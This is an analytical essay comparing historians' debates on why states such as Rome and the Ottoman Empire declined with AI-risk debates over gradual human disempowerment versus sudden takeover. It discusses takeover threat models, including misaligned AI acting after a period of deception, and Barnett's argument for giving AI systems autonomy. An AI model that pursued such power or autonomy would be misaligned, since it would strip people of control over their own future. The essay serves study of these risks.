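# One cause or many: explanations of the decline of states as models for gradual human disempowerment by AI

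## The two debates and the terms they share

Historians have argued for centuries over why states lose control of their own affairs. The best-known case is the Western Roman Empire. In the year 400, its government taxed and defended territory from Britain to North Africa. By 500, that government no longer existed, and Gothic, Frankish and Vandal kings ruled most of its former provinces. Some historians think one cause was decisive, such as invasion by armed peoples from across the frontier. Others think the empire fell through a combination of invasion, civil war, falling tax revenue and the defection of local elites, none of which would have ended it alone.

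Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar dispute about how humanity might lose control of its own affairs. Some expect that the loss, if it happened, would be sudden. A very capable AI system, or several acting together, would turn against the people who run it and seize power. Others describe a gradual loss in which people hand over work, decisions and public life to machines a piece at a time, each time for an ordinary reason. Nobody seizes power, but eventually what people want has little effect on what happens.

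The likeness makes history a possible source of models for the AI debate. But historians of Rome know the outcome and disagree about how it came about, while AI researchers can only watch what may be early steps and argue about where they lead. An explanation built with hindsight may therefore fit the AI case badly, even where the two cases look alike in outline.

### Gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover

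*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces people in them. This loss would not require a sudden takeover. People would be disempowered once they could no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI focused on other dangers. People might misuse AI to mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. A "misaligned" system, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, perhaps after a period of deception.

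Public finance offers the clearest example of how a loss of control could happen without such an act. Kulveit and colleagues reason that if AI earned most of a country's income, the government would get most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and would have little incentive to give citizens a say. Companies that had grown rich by replacing their staff could spend some of their gains influencing policy and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. A firm that held back out of principle would fall behind firms that did not.

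No machine disobeys anyone in this sequence, which is its sharpest contrast with a takeover. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, discussed this in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He thinks that even if engineers learned to make AI systems follow their operators' goals faithfully, humans could still lose control of the future through competition between companies and between states. If he is right, a complete technical solution to the takeover problem would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

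"Gradual" describes only the path to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect the outcome to be global and permanent, and think it could plausibly include human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a large share of the world's resources.

How quickly people lose control is a separate question from how many causes are involved, although "gradual" and "many causes" often appear together. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines gradual disempowerment in similar terms, as a permanent loss of human agency that needs no malice and no sudden jump in what AI can do. Yet the paper names one primary mechanism, in which institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people lack the expertise and the standing to contest what AI systems decide. A sudden takeover, by contrast, might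 need several things to go wrong at once: a flaw in training, tests that missed it, weak security, and a rival close enough behind to discourage delay.

### Causes, triggers and conditions

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about. The term comes from computer security, where engineers list the ways an attacker could get into a system before deciding what to defend. To write one for human disempowerment by AI, a researcher has to state who adopts AI, why others follow, and why people do not notice or cannot turn back. Critics can then dispute any of these points, whereas they could not test the bare claim that AI might disempower humanity.

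Two terms come from the historians' debate. A polity is any organised political unit, such as a city-state, a kingdom or an empire. The word is useful because "state" suggests ministries, borders and passports, which many of the polities historians compare did not have. Historiography is the study of how historians have explained the past and of their disputes about it. It matters here because anyone who uses the fall of Rome as a model for AI is relying on some historian's explanation of it. A writer who cites Rome as a lesson in how small weaknesses add up is taking a side in a dispute among specialists, perhaps without knowing it exists.

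The most important term the two debates share is "cause". Both need it to mean a factor without which the outcome would not have followed. To test whether a factor was a cause, we imagine the same case without it, keep everything else the same, and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. Nobody can rerun the fifth century, so the answer has to rest on knowledge of how such things generally work, or on a comparison with a similar case where the factor was absent.

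Which factor looks like "the" cause of an outcome depends partly on how narrowly one describes the outcome. Suppose that a car with a worn battery fails to start on the first freezing morning of the winter. The frost is the trigger, the event that set off an outcome which underlying conditions had made possible. The wear in the battery is the underlying condition. Both made a difference that morning, because the car would have started in milder weather or with a new battery. The worn battery also explains why the car broke down at some point that winter, but that particular frost does not, because the next cold night would have had the same effect.

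Two historians who give different causes for "the fall of Rome" may be explaining different outcomes. In 476 the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last western emperor to rule in Italy. The coup explains why the line of emperors in Italy ended that year, but it explains very little of the loss of Britain, Gaul, Spain and Africa, since by then the emperor's government controlled little beyond Italy.

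A similar question arises in the AI debate. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the most likely future combines both kinds of loss, with people gradually losing some of their power before an attempt to align an AI system fails or a much faster takeover follows. The takeover would then mark the date of the loss, but it would be unclear whether the earlier erosion had been necessary for it, meaning that people with their old influence intact would have prevented it. An observer who saw only the last month would report a sudden takeover, but might well describe the loss differently after following the previous twenty years.

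In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a Czech Academy of Sciences critique of the gradual scenarios, Jedlička (2026) holds that technology usually belongs among the conditions. Jedlička describes inventions as catalysts, which change economic relations or the flow of information but do not move history by themselves. The printing press, for example, was a major condition for the mass spread of Reformation ideas in Europe, and so a difference-maker, but it had that effect only together with political openings and people who framed the grievances and organised around them. The same caution applies to the sentence "AI caused the loss of human control". Even if the loss would not have happened without AI, the sentence leaves out whatever else had to be in place.

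### Writers who have joined the two subjects

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the history of states to explain why institutions serve people. Their argument depends on the observation that rulers have needed their subjects' labour, taxes and military service. They grant that governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised mass murder. But every such government still relied on people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet their basic needs would eventually collapse. Collapse has therefore limited how badly a state could treat its population, and AI could remove that limit. Duvenaud made the same point to Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

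Luke Kemp, who studies threats to humanity's survival at the University of Cambridge, starts from collapse. His book *Goliath's Curse* (Penguin, 2025) is a history of humanity through its collapses, "from Neanderthals to AI". Kemp analysed more than 400 collapses over 5,000 years, according to ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely*. His theory has a condition and a trigger. Large states grow more oppressive and more brittle until a "stone" hits them in the right place, as a reviewer summarises it in Audible's *Goliath's Curse (and the Agents of Doom!)*. Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* presents the book as an attempt to systematise collapse, with some rules that still hold for today's global society.

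Kemp treats AI mainly as a new danger to societies that were already brittle, alongside climate change and nuclear war. He also says, as quoted in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, that corporations and, increasingly, algorithms resemble today's most powerful political leaders, in whom he sees narcissism, psychopathy and manipulation. *Gradual Disempowerment* addresses a different concern, that states may stop needing people. A state could collapse because of AI, or be run by bad rulers with AI's help, and still need its people. Kemp's evidence bears on how accumulated weakness and sudden shocks combine, and less directly on what happens when machines take over the population's work.

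Jedlička uses history to argue that the gradual scenarios overlook how people tend to fight when they are losing their place. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their trade, and from 1830 farm labourers in the Swing Riots smashed threshing machines. Jedlička calls the historical analogies "mainly heuristic", meaning that they point to patterns to look for and do not predict that AI will repeat any of them. This caution is sensible because the Luddites lost, so their revolt is good evidence that people resist but rather poor evidence that resistance succeeds.

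These writers have variously taken from the past a reason why states served people, a pattern in how states fell, and a record of revolt against machines. No settled literature combines such material with the historians' dispute over whether states decline from one cause or many to examine whether that dispute can help anyone choose between threat models for AI. Some steps in the comparison therefore lack established authority.

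The hardest of those steps concerns who loses control, and to whom. When the western empire fell, a government lost its provinces to other people. Duvenaud's examples are closer to the AI case, because in them a group loses its hold on a society that goes on to prosper. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. But aristocrats and kings lost their wealth and power to other people, such as merchants, manufacturers and members of parliament. History has no case of people in general losing control to something that isn't human.

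### Public attention in 2026

Gradual disempowerment was a specialists' subject until general news outlets took it up in the autumn of 2026. On 19 October CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* by the reporter Shaun Raviv, which opens with the stream of new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to the summary under the headline, researchers think the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now, and one of them calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The headline also describes the scenario as one that may be the hardest to stop. The editors assumed that their readers had never heard of it, which shows how new the idea was outside the field.

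Three weeks earlier, the same broadcaster had covered the scenario in which people might lose control suddenly. In CBS News' *AI risks*, the correspondent David Pogue asked Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner about AI that teaches itself to become smarter and about fears of systems "going rogue". He also asked Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google's AI program, whether to take such warnings seriously.

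Other outlets also covered the slow version. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, retold the CBS report for the technology site Futurism the next day. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates the role of robots in workplaces, had told CBS that gradual disempowerment was "on the very top of my list", and that many people feel powerless about it because solving it would take an effort by the whole of society. Earlier in the month, Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, an opinion piece for the Israeli news site Ynet, had warned of people steadily surrendering privacy, freedom and judgement because AI keeps producing better-looking answers. This coverage is evidence that the idea is circulating, but it doesn't measure how many people believe it.

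The popular version also differs from the researchers' version in focusing on individuals rather than institutions, which affects the comparison with states. Landymore's examples are students who let a chatbot think for them and hikers who followed an AI's route onto a dangerous mountain. Hochman, too, writes about individuals who give up their own judgement. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a woman who never let a machine make a decision for her could still lose her influence, because her employer no longer needed her work and her government no longer needed her taxes.

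## Decline, collapse, transformation and loss of control

Historians have to settle what happened to a state before they can argue about why it fell. "Rome fell" may mean that people in the western provinces grew poorer, that a government stopped existing, that a Christian world replaced a pagan one, or that emperors no longer gave the orders. An explanation of one of these changes may not explain the others.

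Decline is a fall in power or welfare. A state loses power when it can no longer win wars, hold territory or collect revenue as it once did. Its people's welfare falls when they eat worse, die younger or live in poorer houses. One can fall while the other rises, as in Britain after 1945, when the country lost an empire and its people grew richer.

Collapse is a rapid loss of political complexity. Within a few generations at most, tax offices, law courts, standing armies and provincial governors disappear, and smaller, simpler units take their place. Transformation is change without net loss. New institutions and beliefs replace old ones, but people afterwards are on balance no worse off. Whether there is a net loss depends on a judgement about what to count, so two historians can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether a society declined or merely changed.

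In a loss of control, the nominal ruler keeps the title but no longer determines what the government does, though the polity may thrive. Delegation can look the same from outside, since every ruler leaves most decisions to others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end humanity or its influence, notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to alter objectives, rules and authority. By that test, a king who leaves the treasury to a minister has delegated if he can still dismiss the minister, and has lost control of the treasury if he can't.

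### Rome: a changed culture and a poorer West

The historian Peter Brown gave the transformation view of Rome its classic form in *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971). *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, a World Archaeology review of a later book that takes the opposing view, credits Brown with laying the foundations of current thinking about the period. Brown followed the Mediterranean world from the second century to the eighth, looked east to Syria, Egypt and Persia as well as west to Gaul, and wrote mostly about religion and culture. Seen that way, the period was inventive. Christianity grew from a minority sect into the religion of the empire, monks and holy men won an authority that no Roman magistrate had held, and Islam arose.

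The Oxford historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins thinks this picture leaves out a catastrophe. *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* argues that the end of Roman power threw people in the West back to a standard of living typical of prehistoric times. Ward-Perkins scorns the idea that the newcomers settled in peacefully, like a late guest given a chair at a village tea party, and writes that these guests came uninvited with a large family and "headed straight for the cake stand".

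Ward-Perkins's evidence comes mostly from everyday objects. Porreca, in *Resource Depletion III*, sorts it into pottery, low-value copper coins and indications that poorer people could read. Pottery matters most because it survives in huge quantities and archaeologists can tell from its shape and clay when and where it was made. They can then work out how far a pot travelled, and a good pot in a poor house shows that poorer people could afford one. In an extract from *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), Ward-Perkins describes a peasant in northern Italy who might eat from tableware made near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. He estimates that pottery this good, plentiful and widespread did not appear in the same lands again until perhaps the fourteenth century.

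The scale of production at the empire's height supports him. According to Times Higher Education's *The end of the world as they knew it*, Monte Testaccio, a hill in Rome, consists of the broken remains of 53 million jars that once held 6 billion litres of oil, and kilns at La Graufesenque in southern France fired 30,000 pots at a time. But those kilns worked at that scale for a century after AD 20, long before the western government began to fail. Comparing the first century with the seventh shows that the economy shrank a great deal, but not when. Pots are also a better guide to trade and specialised work than to health. Measurements of skeletons from central Italy suggest that people there were shorter under Roman rule than before or after it, which is hard to reconcile with a simple fall in welfare.

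Ward-Perkins is more convincing than Brown about material life in the West, which is what he measures. Brown was describing other changes over a larger area, which included eastern provinces where cities and trade prospered well into the sixth century. The western state collapsed, western living standards declined, and religion changed across the whole Mediterranean. The last western emperors also lost control. Between 456 and 472 the general Ricimer installed and removed several of them without taking the title himself. The explanation for Ricimer's power may not explain the decline in living standards, such as the disappearance of tiled roofs.

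### The Ottoman decline that specialists gave up

For most of the twentieth century, historians described Ottoman history as a golden age under Suleiman the Magnificent, who reigned from 1520 to 1566, followed by a decline that lasted until the empire ended after the First World War. Bernard Lewis gave the best-known account of this decline in a 1958 article. He argued that after Suleiman, princes grew up confined to the palace, with no experience of government, and became incompetent sultans. In his account, the bureaucracy and the army decayed under them, trade moved to the Atlantic and the sea route around Africa, inflation ruined the coinage, and private contractors who had bought the right to collect taxes squeezed the peasants.

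Most specialists have abandoned this account since the 1970s, largely because of what they found in the Ottoman archives. The timar system, under which cavalrymen lived off the revenue of land assigned by the sultan, did break down, but such cavalry was becoming obsolete and the government needed cash to pay infantry with muskets. By the 1690s infantry made up 50 to 60 per cent of the army, about the same share as in the rival Habsburg army. Lewis took changes in the land registers as a sign of slack administration, but they reflected a new way of assessing taxes. In the late sixteenth century, Asian merchants still carried four times as much spice by the Red Sea routes as the Portuguese carried round Africa. The treasury struggled through the seventeenth century but entered the eighteenth with a surplus, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of continuous decay.

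Comparison with other states further weakened the case for decline. Inflation and the rising cost of war strained governments all over Europe at the time, and few historians conclude that France was therefore in terminal decline. Specialists now write of crisis and adaptation, and reject the idea of a continuous decline from 1566. They accept that the empire lost wars and territory, and that its army fell behind its rivals after the 1760s. The older view owed a good deal to hindsight. Because the empire did eventually end, earlier historians treated each difficulty as the start of its fall and overlooked the recoveries.

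They had also relied on unreliable sources, the books of advice that Ottoman officials wrote for sultans. These officials judged their own day against an ideal called the Circle of Justice, in which a just ruler let his subjects prosper and their prosperity strengthened him. Many of them reported that the circle had broken since Suleiman's time. But Mustafa Âlî, one of the most influential, was bitter at having missed promotion and court patronage, and others seem to have been defending the standing of their own class. Complaining about the times was also a literary convention, which writers had followed even during Suleiman's reign.

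Âlî could be right despite his grudge, but until an independent source such as a budget or a muster roll confirms his complaint, it is evidence only about him. Reports that people are losing their influence to AI need the same check, because many come from writers, programmers and others whose own position AI threatens. Researchers who already expect disempowerment may also treat every new use of AI as an early symptom, much as hindsight can lead historians to treat every event before a collapse as a sign of it. Complaints can also understate a loss. Ottoman officials complained of a general decline that was not happening, but people who lost control of their society while living in comfort might hardly complain at all.

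### Rulers who kept the title

The last Merovingian kings of the Franks are the standard example of rulers who kept the throne after losing power. From the late seventh century, power in the Frankish kingdom passed to the mayors of the palace, who had begun as heads of the royal household. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, described the final kings as long-haired men who sat on the throne, gave ambassadors answers others had taught them, and travelled by ox-cart from the one estate they still owned. When one of these kings died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel appointed no successor and ruled without a king until his own death four years later. Charles's son Pippin deposed the last Merovingian in 751 and took the crown.

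Einhard served the family that had replaced these kings, so, like Mustafa Âlî, he was an interested witness. In surviving judgments from around 700, the royal court ruled against two sons of the mayor of the time, which suggests that the kings lost control later, and less completely, than Einhard implies. Although the Merovingians lost all their power, the Frankish kingdom grew under the mayors and their descendants until Charlemagne ruled most of western Europe.

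The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Islamic world from Baghdad, lost control to soldiers they had recruited for their own protection. In the 830s the caliph al-Mu'tasim built an army of Turkish slave soldiers who had no ties to local factions and so, he hoped, would be loyal only to him. In 861 some of them murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Four more caliphs followed in nine years, and at least three died violently. The caliphate recovered later in the century, but in 936 a caliph handed the army and the revenue to a commander, and in 945 the Buyids, a military family from northern Iran, occupied Baghdad. They blinded and deposed one caliph and kept his successors as figureheads, whose names still appeared on coins and in the Friday sermon. By then provincial dynasties had taken most of the empire's territory and taxes, so in this case loss of control accompanied decline.

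Japan kept the arrangement longest. Emperors had already yielded much of their power to regents from the Fujiwara family when Minamoto no Yoritomo took the title of shogun, or supreme military commander, in 1192. Within a generation the shoguns were figureheads too, and regents from the Hōjō family governed in their name. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, from 1603 to 1868, the emperor lived in Kyoto under rules that required him to devote himself to scholarship. The country had more than two centuries of internal peace. Its population roughly doubled during the first, and Edo, now Tokyo, became one of the largest cities in the world.

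Both the caliphs and the emperors eventually tried to regain power. In the twelfth century the caliphs rebuilt an army and governed Iraq again until the Mongols came in 1258. In Japan, the retired emperor Go-Toba raised an army against the shogunate in 1221, lost, and went into exile. The Meiji Restoration of 1868 formally returned power to the emperor, though most of it went to the samurai who had acted in his name. Loss of control can therefore last for centuries and still be reversible, at least where the ruler keeps a recognised title and can find people willing to fight for it.

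The Merovingian royal title survived because the people with real power needed it. In the middle of the seventh century, a mayor of the palace named Grimoald put his own son on a Frankish throne, and rival nobles had Grimoald killed. A century later Pippin took the throne himself, after the pope agreed that the man with the power should have the title. The Church could now make him a legitimate king, so he no longer needed a Merovingian one and sent the last of them to a monastery.

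### Which outcome gradual disempowerment resembles

Of the four outcomes, gradual disempowerment is closest to loss of control. Collapse fits badly, because companies, ministries and markets might grow larger and more complex as people lost their place in them. Decline fits only part of it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in economies, cultures and states. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI systems but may live well, perhaps better than they do now. Absolute disempowerment is also a decline in welfare, because people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

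Citizens in the relative case would resemble the emperor in Kyoto. Elections would still take place, but their results would matter about as much as an imperial decree did in 1700. Kulveit and colleagues write of humans who "nominally maintain sovereignty", and *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes an end state in which people still have the vote and formal authority but the real decisions happen elsewhere. *Position*, the conference version of the original paper (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), names voting and consumer choice as explicit controls that could weaken in this way.

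Rulers who keep formal authority but lose their influence can later regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human agency from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence, and uses a low score to describe a single moment. Permanent disempowerment also requires that no realistic means of restoring influence remain. The caliphs of 945 would have scored close to 0, but their successors recovered. Kulveit and colleagues expect no such recovery, so the figurehead cases support their description of the loss better than their claim that it would last.

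AI systems could also gain power without people losing any. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, complains that most discussion of takeovers shows that AI might seize vast power but neglects the further step to human disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three mechanisms that Bales considers for that step: AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in settling humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The Buyids dominated the caliph they blinded, whereas relative disempowerment looks more like disenfranchisement, which someone could suffer without ever receiving an order from a machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI at all, in which case there would be no loss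 of control of the relevant kind.

An important weakness of the comparison with figureheads is that a Merovingian king was one man, while in gradual disempowerment the figurehead is the whole population. Most Franks probably noticed little difference when the mayor took over. Kulveit and colleagues' own example, the Indigenous cultures of North America, is better here because whole peoples lost control of their surroundings while a new society prospered around them. Many of those cultures survive, and tribal nations in the United States have kept a form of legal sovereignty since the nineteenth century, though the federal government can override it.

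But the example belongs nearer to the absolute end of the scale. Disease, war and expulsion killed or displaced much of the population, and governments sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. This was conquest by other humans, but it still shows that a people can keep its identity and some of its formal rights after losing the power to protect its land, and that living within a prosperous society does not guarantee its welfare.

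David Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment to come first and absolute disempowerment later. He told Wiblin that goods and services would become very cheap and that people might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grew. Trouble would start once that economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again, perhaps land or energy. An acre that kept one family comfortable could then run a vast number of digital minds, and the family's use of it might come to seem "criminally decadent". Duvenaud says that whether people would keep their property until then is one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

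### The precedent of the aristocracy

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, questioned whether losing control would be so bad if people stayed comfortable. He did so in a comment on 30 January 2025, the day that Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He compared humans to the European aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, a loss that hardly anyone now regrets. Barnett gave two reasons. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because industry created new wealth rather than just redistributing the old. Everyone else also gained, and their interests counted too. By analogy, humans could grow richer through trade with AI systems even as their share of power shrank, and the AI systems might have interests that matter too.

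Beren Millidge, who introduced the analogy, drew a gloomier lesson from it. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge asked why landowners, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, failed to keep their position. Part of the answer is that newcomers capture some of the wealth from each round of growth. Suppose existing owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth in each round, and each round dwarfs the wealth that came before. The original owners' share then falls by about 1 per cent a round and halves after 69 rounds. If existing owners capture only 50 per cent, which Millidge thinks is probably more than incumbents manage in practice, the original owners have an eighth after three rounds. But Millidge expects people to live much better during this process, as many descendants of aristocrats do now.

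The British record mostly supports Barnett's claim about individuals. Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy*, a textbook account, reports that a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century and that landowners dominated Parliament for most of that century. Duvenaud's impression is that aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. But Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found from the probate records of hereditary peers that their economic decline began only after the First World War. Britain may be an unusually favourable case, since the nobles of revolutionary France and Russia lost their estates and often their lives. A commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that people notice the royal families who survived and forget the others.

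In the forum thread, Ian Turner asked Barnett what humans would have to sell once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that humans could live off property, as pensioners do. He said the law would protect them, as it protects any individual today from the far greater strength of everybody else. Turner doubted that such laws would bind a superior intelligence, and asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

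Neither of them quite spelled out the difference these questions suggest, which is that aristocrats stayed citizens of a human society. A duke who lost his rents still had the protection of courts and police that other people wanted for themselves. His children could marry into industrial fortunes or become bankers. Most importantly, he needed the same food, air and medicine as his former tenants, so a government that looked after the majority almost inevitably looked after him too. People in an economy that AI systems ran for their own purposes would lack this protection, because machines do not eat and could do without clean water or farmland. The law might still protect humans, but only for their own sake.

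Barnett answers part of this in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a longer statement of the case, where he limits his defence to peaceful disempowerment. He excludes any future in which AI systems take all of humanity's wealth, strip people of their rights or make the planet too hot to live on. He therefore defends only relative disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues could accept much of what he says about it while denying that it would stay relative. They would still disagree with him about the value of AI systems' own goals. Barnett thinks that advanced AI systems will probably have rich preferences that deserve weight. When Wiblin put a similar view to Duvenaud, Duvenaud replied that people could still choose to create such beings if they kept control, but could not choose anything else once they had lost it.

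## What it means to say that a decline had one cause

Hardly any historian thinks that a single thing ended the Western Roman Empire and that nothing else mattered. Many do call one cause "decisive", but they mean different things by the word. Take the Huns, nomads from the steppe who reached the lands north of the Black Sea in the 370s and drove many Goths to seek refuge inside the Roman frontier. Someone who blames the Huns for the fall of the West could mean any of five things:

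- The Huns were the only cause. Nothing else about the empire or its neighbours made a difference.
- The Huns were enough by themselves. They would have destroyed the western empire whatever condition they found it in.
- The Huns mattered most. Other causes contributed, but less.
- The Huns lay behind the other causes. Invasions, lost taxes and civil wars followed from their arrival.
- The Huns were the final trigger. The empire was by then so weak that some shock was bound to finish it, and the Huns happened to supply one.

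These claims need different evidence. Evidence that civil war had already weakened the West refutes the claim that the Huns were the only cause, but if anything strengthens the claim that they were the trigger. The survival of the eastern empire is strong evidence against the claim that the Huns were enough by themselves. Attila's armies devastated its Balkan provinces in the 440s and extorted large payments of gold, but the eastern empire lasted about another thousand years.

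The claim that the Huns mattered most is the hardest to test. When an outcome needs two causes at once, nobody can divide the credit between them, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length. A historian can still ask removing which cause would have saved the empire in the wider range of circumstances, but that question is about what might have happened and rarely has a firm answer.

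### A short circuit and a house fire

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) explains what people usually mean when they say that one event caused another. Suppose a house catches fire and experts blame a short circuit. They don't mean that the fire needed a short circuit, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also don't mean that the short circuit was enough by itself, because the house would not have burned if there had been nothing flammable nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place.

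The short circuit was one of a set of conditions that together were enough to start a fire, and the others would not have started it without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. Let A be the short circuit, X the other conditions in the set, and Y any other combination of conditions that could set the house on fire. The house burns if and only if (A and X) or Y, and neither A nor X is enough by itself.

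To say that A caused the fire, then, is usually to claim that A is a condition of this kind, that A occurred, that X was in place, and that none of the combinations in Y was complete on that occasion. A critic of the experts has to deny at least one of these claims. The experts can know that the short circuit caused the fire without knowing everything that X and Y contain, such as every other way a house can burn down.

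By this definition, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler also caused the fire. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people choose "the" cause from among such conditions in a "capricious manner". Most philosophers now agree that the choice has no objective basis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré objected that the choice is too predictable to be capricious. Hardly anyone blames a fire on the oxygen in the room; people blame something abnormal, such as a short circuit, or something that somebody did deliberately.

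Mackie argues that every causal question has a background, which he calls the causal field. Suppose a man who has had a dose of radiation develops skin cancer. If his family ask why he became ill now and not earlier, the radiation may be the answer. If they ask why he became ill when other men with the same exposure did not, the answer must be something else, perhaps his constitution. Historians who ask different questions about the same events will likewise find different causes, which may be one reason why, in 1984, the German historian Alexander Demandt could count 210 explanations of Rome's fall.

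Another of Mackie's examples helps to separate triggers from underlying causes. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had refused, the head of their gang would have sent others. Mackie says they still caused the crime, though one might add that the gang was a deeper cause. Odoacer's coup of 476 was probably similar. He led soldiers whose demand for land in Italy had been refused, and if he had stayed loyal, another officer could have led them.

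### Huns or civil wars

Peter Heather, a historian at King's College London, gives the best-known modern case for outside pressure in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005). In Heather's view, the fourth-century empire was in reasonable health, with a prosperous countryside in most provinces and an army that held the frontiers. In 376, Goths fleeing the newly arrived Huns crossed the Danube, and two years later they destroyed a Roman army at Adrianople and killed the emperor Valens. Heather connects a second wave of invasions to the Huns' later move into central Europe. At the end of 406, Vandals, Alans and Suebi crossed the Rhine, and the western government never managed to expel them.

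The invasions did lasting damage because taxes paid for the army. A province that invaders had occupied or plundered paid less, so the government could afford fewer soldiers and found it harder to protect the next province. The worst loss came in 439, when the Vandals took Carthage and with it the richest provinces in the West. Heather therefore thinks the Huns mattered most and helped cause much of what followed. But he also argues that centuries of Roman aggression and trade had pushed the peoples beyond the frontier into larger and stronger groups, which made the empire partly responsible for its own enemies.

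Adrian Goldsworthy, a military historian, argues that the main cause of Rome's fall was internal. *How Rome Fell* (2009) starts with the death of Marcus Aurelius in 180 and follows nearly three centuries of usurpations and civil wars. Between 235 and 285, more than sixty men tried to seize the throne. Emperors came to fear their own generals more than any foreigner, so they divided provinces and military commands to keep any subordinate from becoming too strong. They also enlarged the bureaucracy, which protected them at the expense of good government. Goldsworthy thinks that the army could still fight well at the end of the fourth century, and that the invaders finished off a state already exhausted by its internal struggles.

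Mackie's causal field explains part of this dispute. If the question is why the West fell in the fifth century rather than the fourth, civil war is a poor answer, because the fourth century had plenty of it, whereas the Huns were new. Civil war is a much better answer to the question of why Rome lost to invaders when it had beaten so many before, because emperors of the first and second centuries had faced far fewer rebellions. But Heather and Goldsworthy also disagree about facts, since Heather thinks the enemies of the fifth century were much more formidable than earlier ones and Goldsworthy doubts it.

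The third century offers the best comparison for judging whether the West would have survived without the Huns. Civil war was at least as frequent then, Goths and Alamanni raided deep into the empire, the Persians captured an emperor, and Gaul had its own ruler for over a decade. Yet by 274 the emperor Aurelian had reunited the empire. Civil war was therefore not enough to destroy it, even alongside serious invasions. The third-century raiders mostly went home or were defeated, whereas the later Goths and Vandals stayed and took over the tax base. This difference favours Heather's explanation.

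But civil war helped the invaders stay. A few months after the Rhine crossing, a usurper named Constantine took the army of Britain to Gaul, and the government in Italy spent much of the next four years fighting him and other rivals. In 409, while Roman armies fought each other, the Vandals and their allies crossed the Pyrenees into Spain. Comparing the west with the eastern empire doesn't show which cause mattered more, because the east was luckier in both respects. The east had fewer civil wars in the first half of the fifth century, and its richest provinces, Egypt and Syria, lay out of the Huns' reach behind the walls of Constantinople and the sea.

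On this evidence, the West would probably have outlasted the fifth century if the Huns had stayed on the steppe. It might also have survived the Huns if its generals had fought the invaders instead of each other. Both the Huns and the civil wars then count as causes in Mackie's sense. The claim that one of them mattered most has much weaker support, because historians can't compare the West with a similar empire that faced the same invasions without civil wars.

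### Lead in the air

Lead poisoning is a more precise proposed cause, because scientists can measure it. In 1965 the sociologist Seabury Colum Gilfillan argued that lead from cooking vessels and doctored wine had made Roman aristocrats infertile and killed their children. *Lead exposure in the Roman Empire* (Simpson and Garvie-Lok, 2026) traces the idea to two earlier German-speaking scholars and reports that classicists have criticised its supporters for reading the ancient texts too freely. Gilfillan dated the start of the aristocracy's decay to the second or first century BC, when Rome was still conquering the Mediterranean.

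The physical evidence for poisoned food is also thin. Roman authors recommended boiling grape juice in lead pans to make a sweet syrup, and modern cooks who followed such recipes produced syrup with up to 1,000 milligrams of lead per litre. But Simpson and Garvie-Lok point out that archaeologists have found few of the pans, although Romans may have melted many down. *Lead poisoning in ancient Rome* notes that the ancient record of chronic poisoning is surprisingly poor, even though Pliny and the architect Vitruvius knew lead could be toxic.

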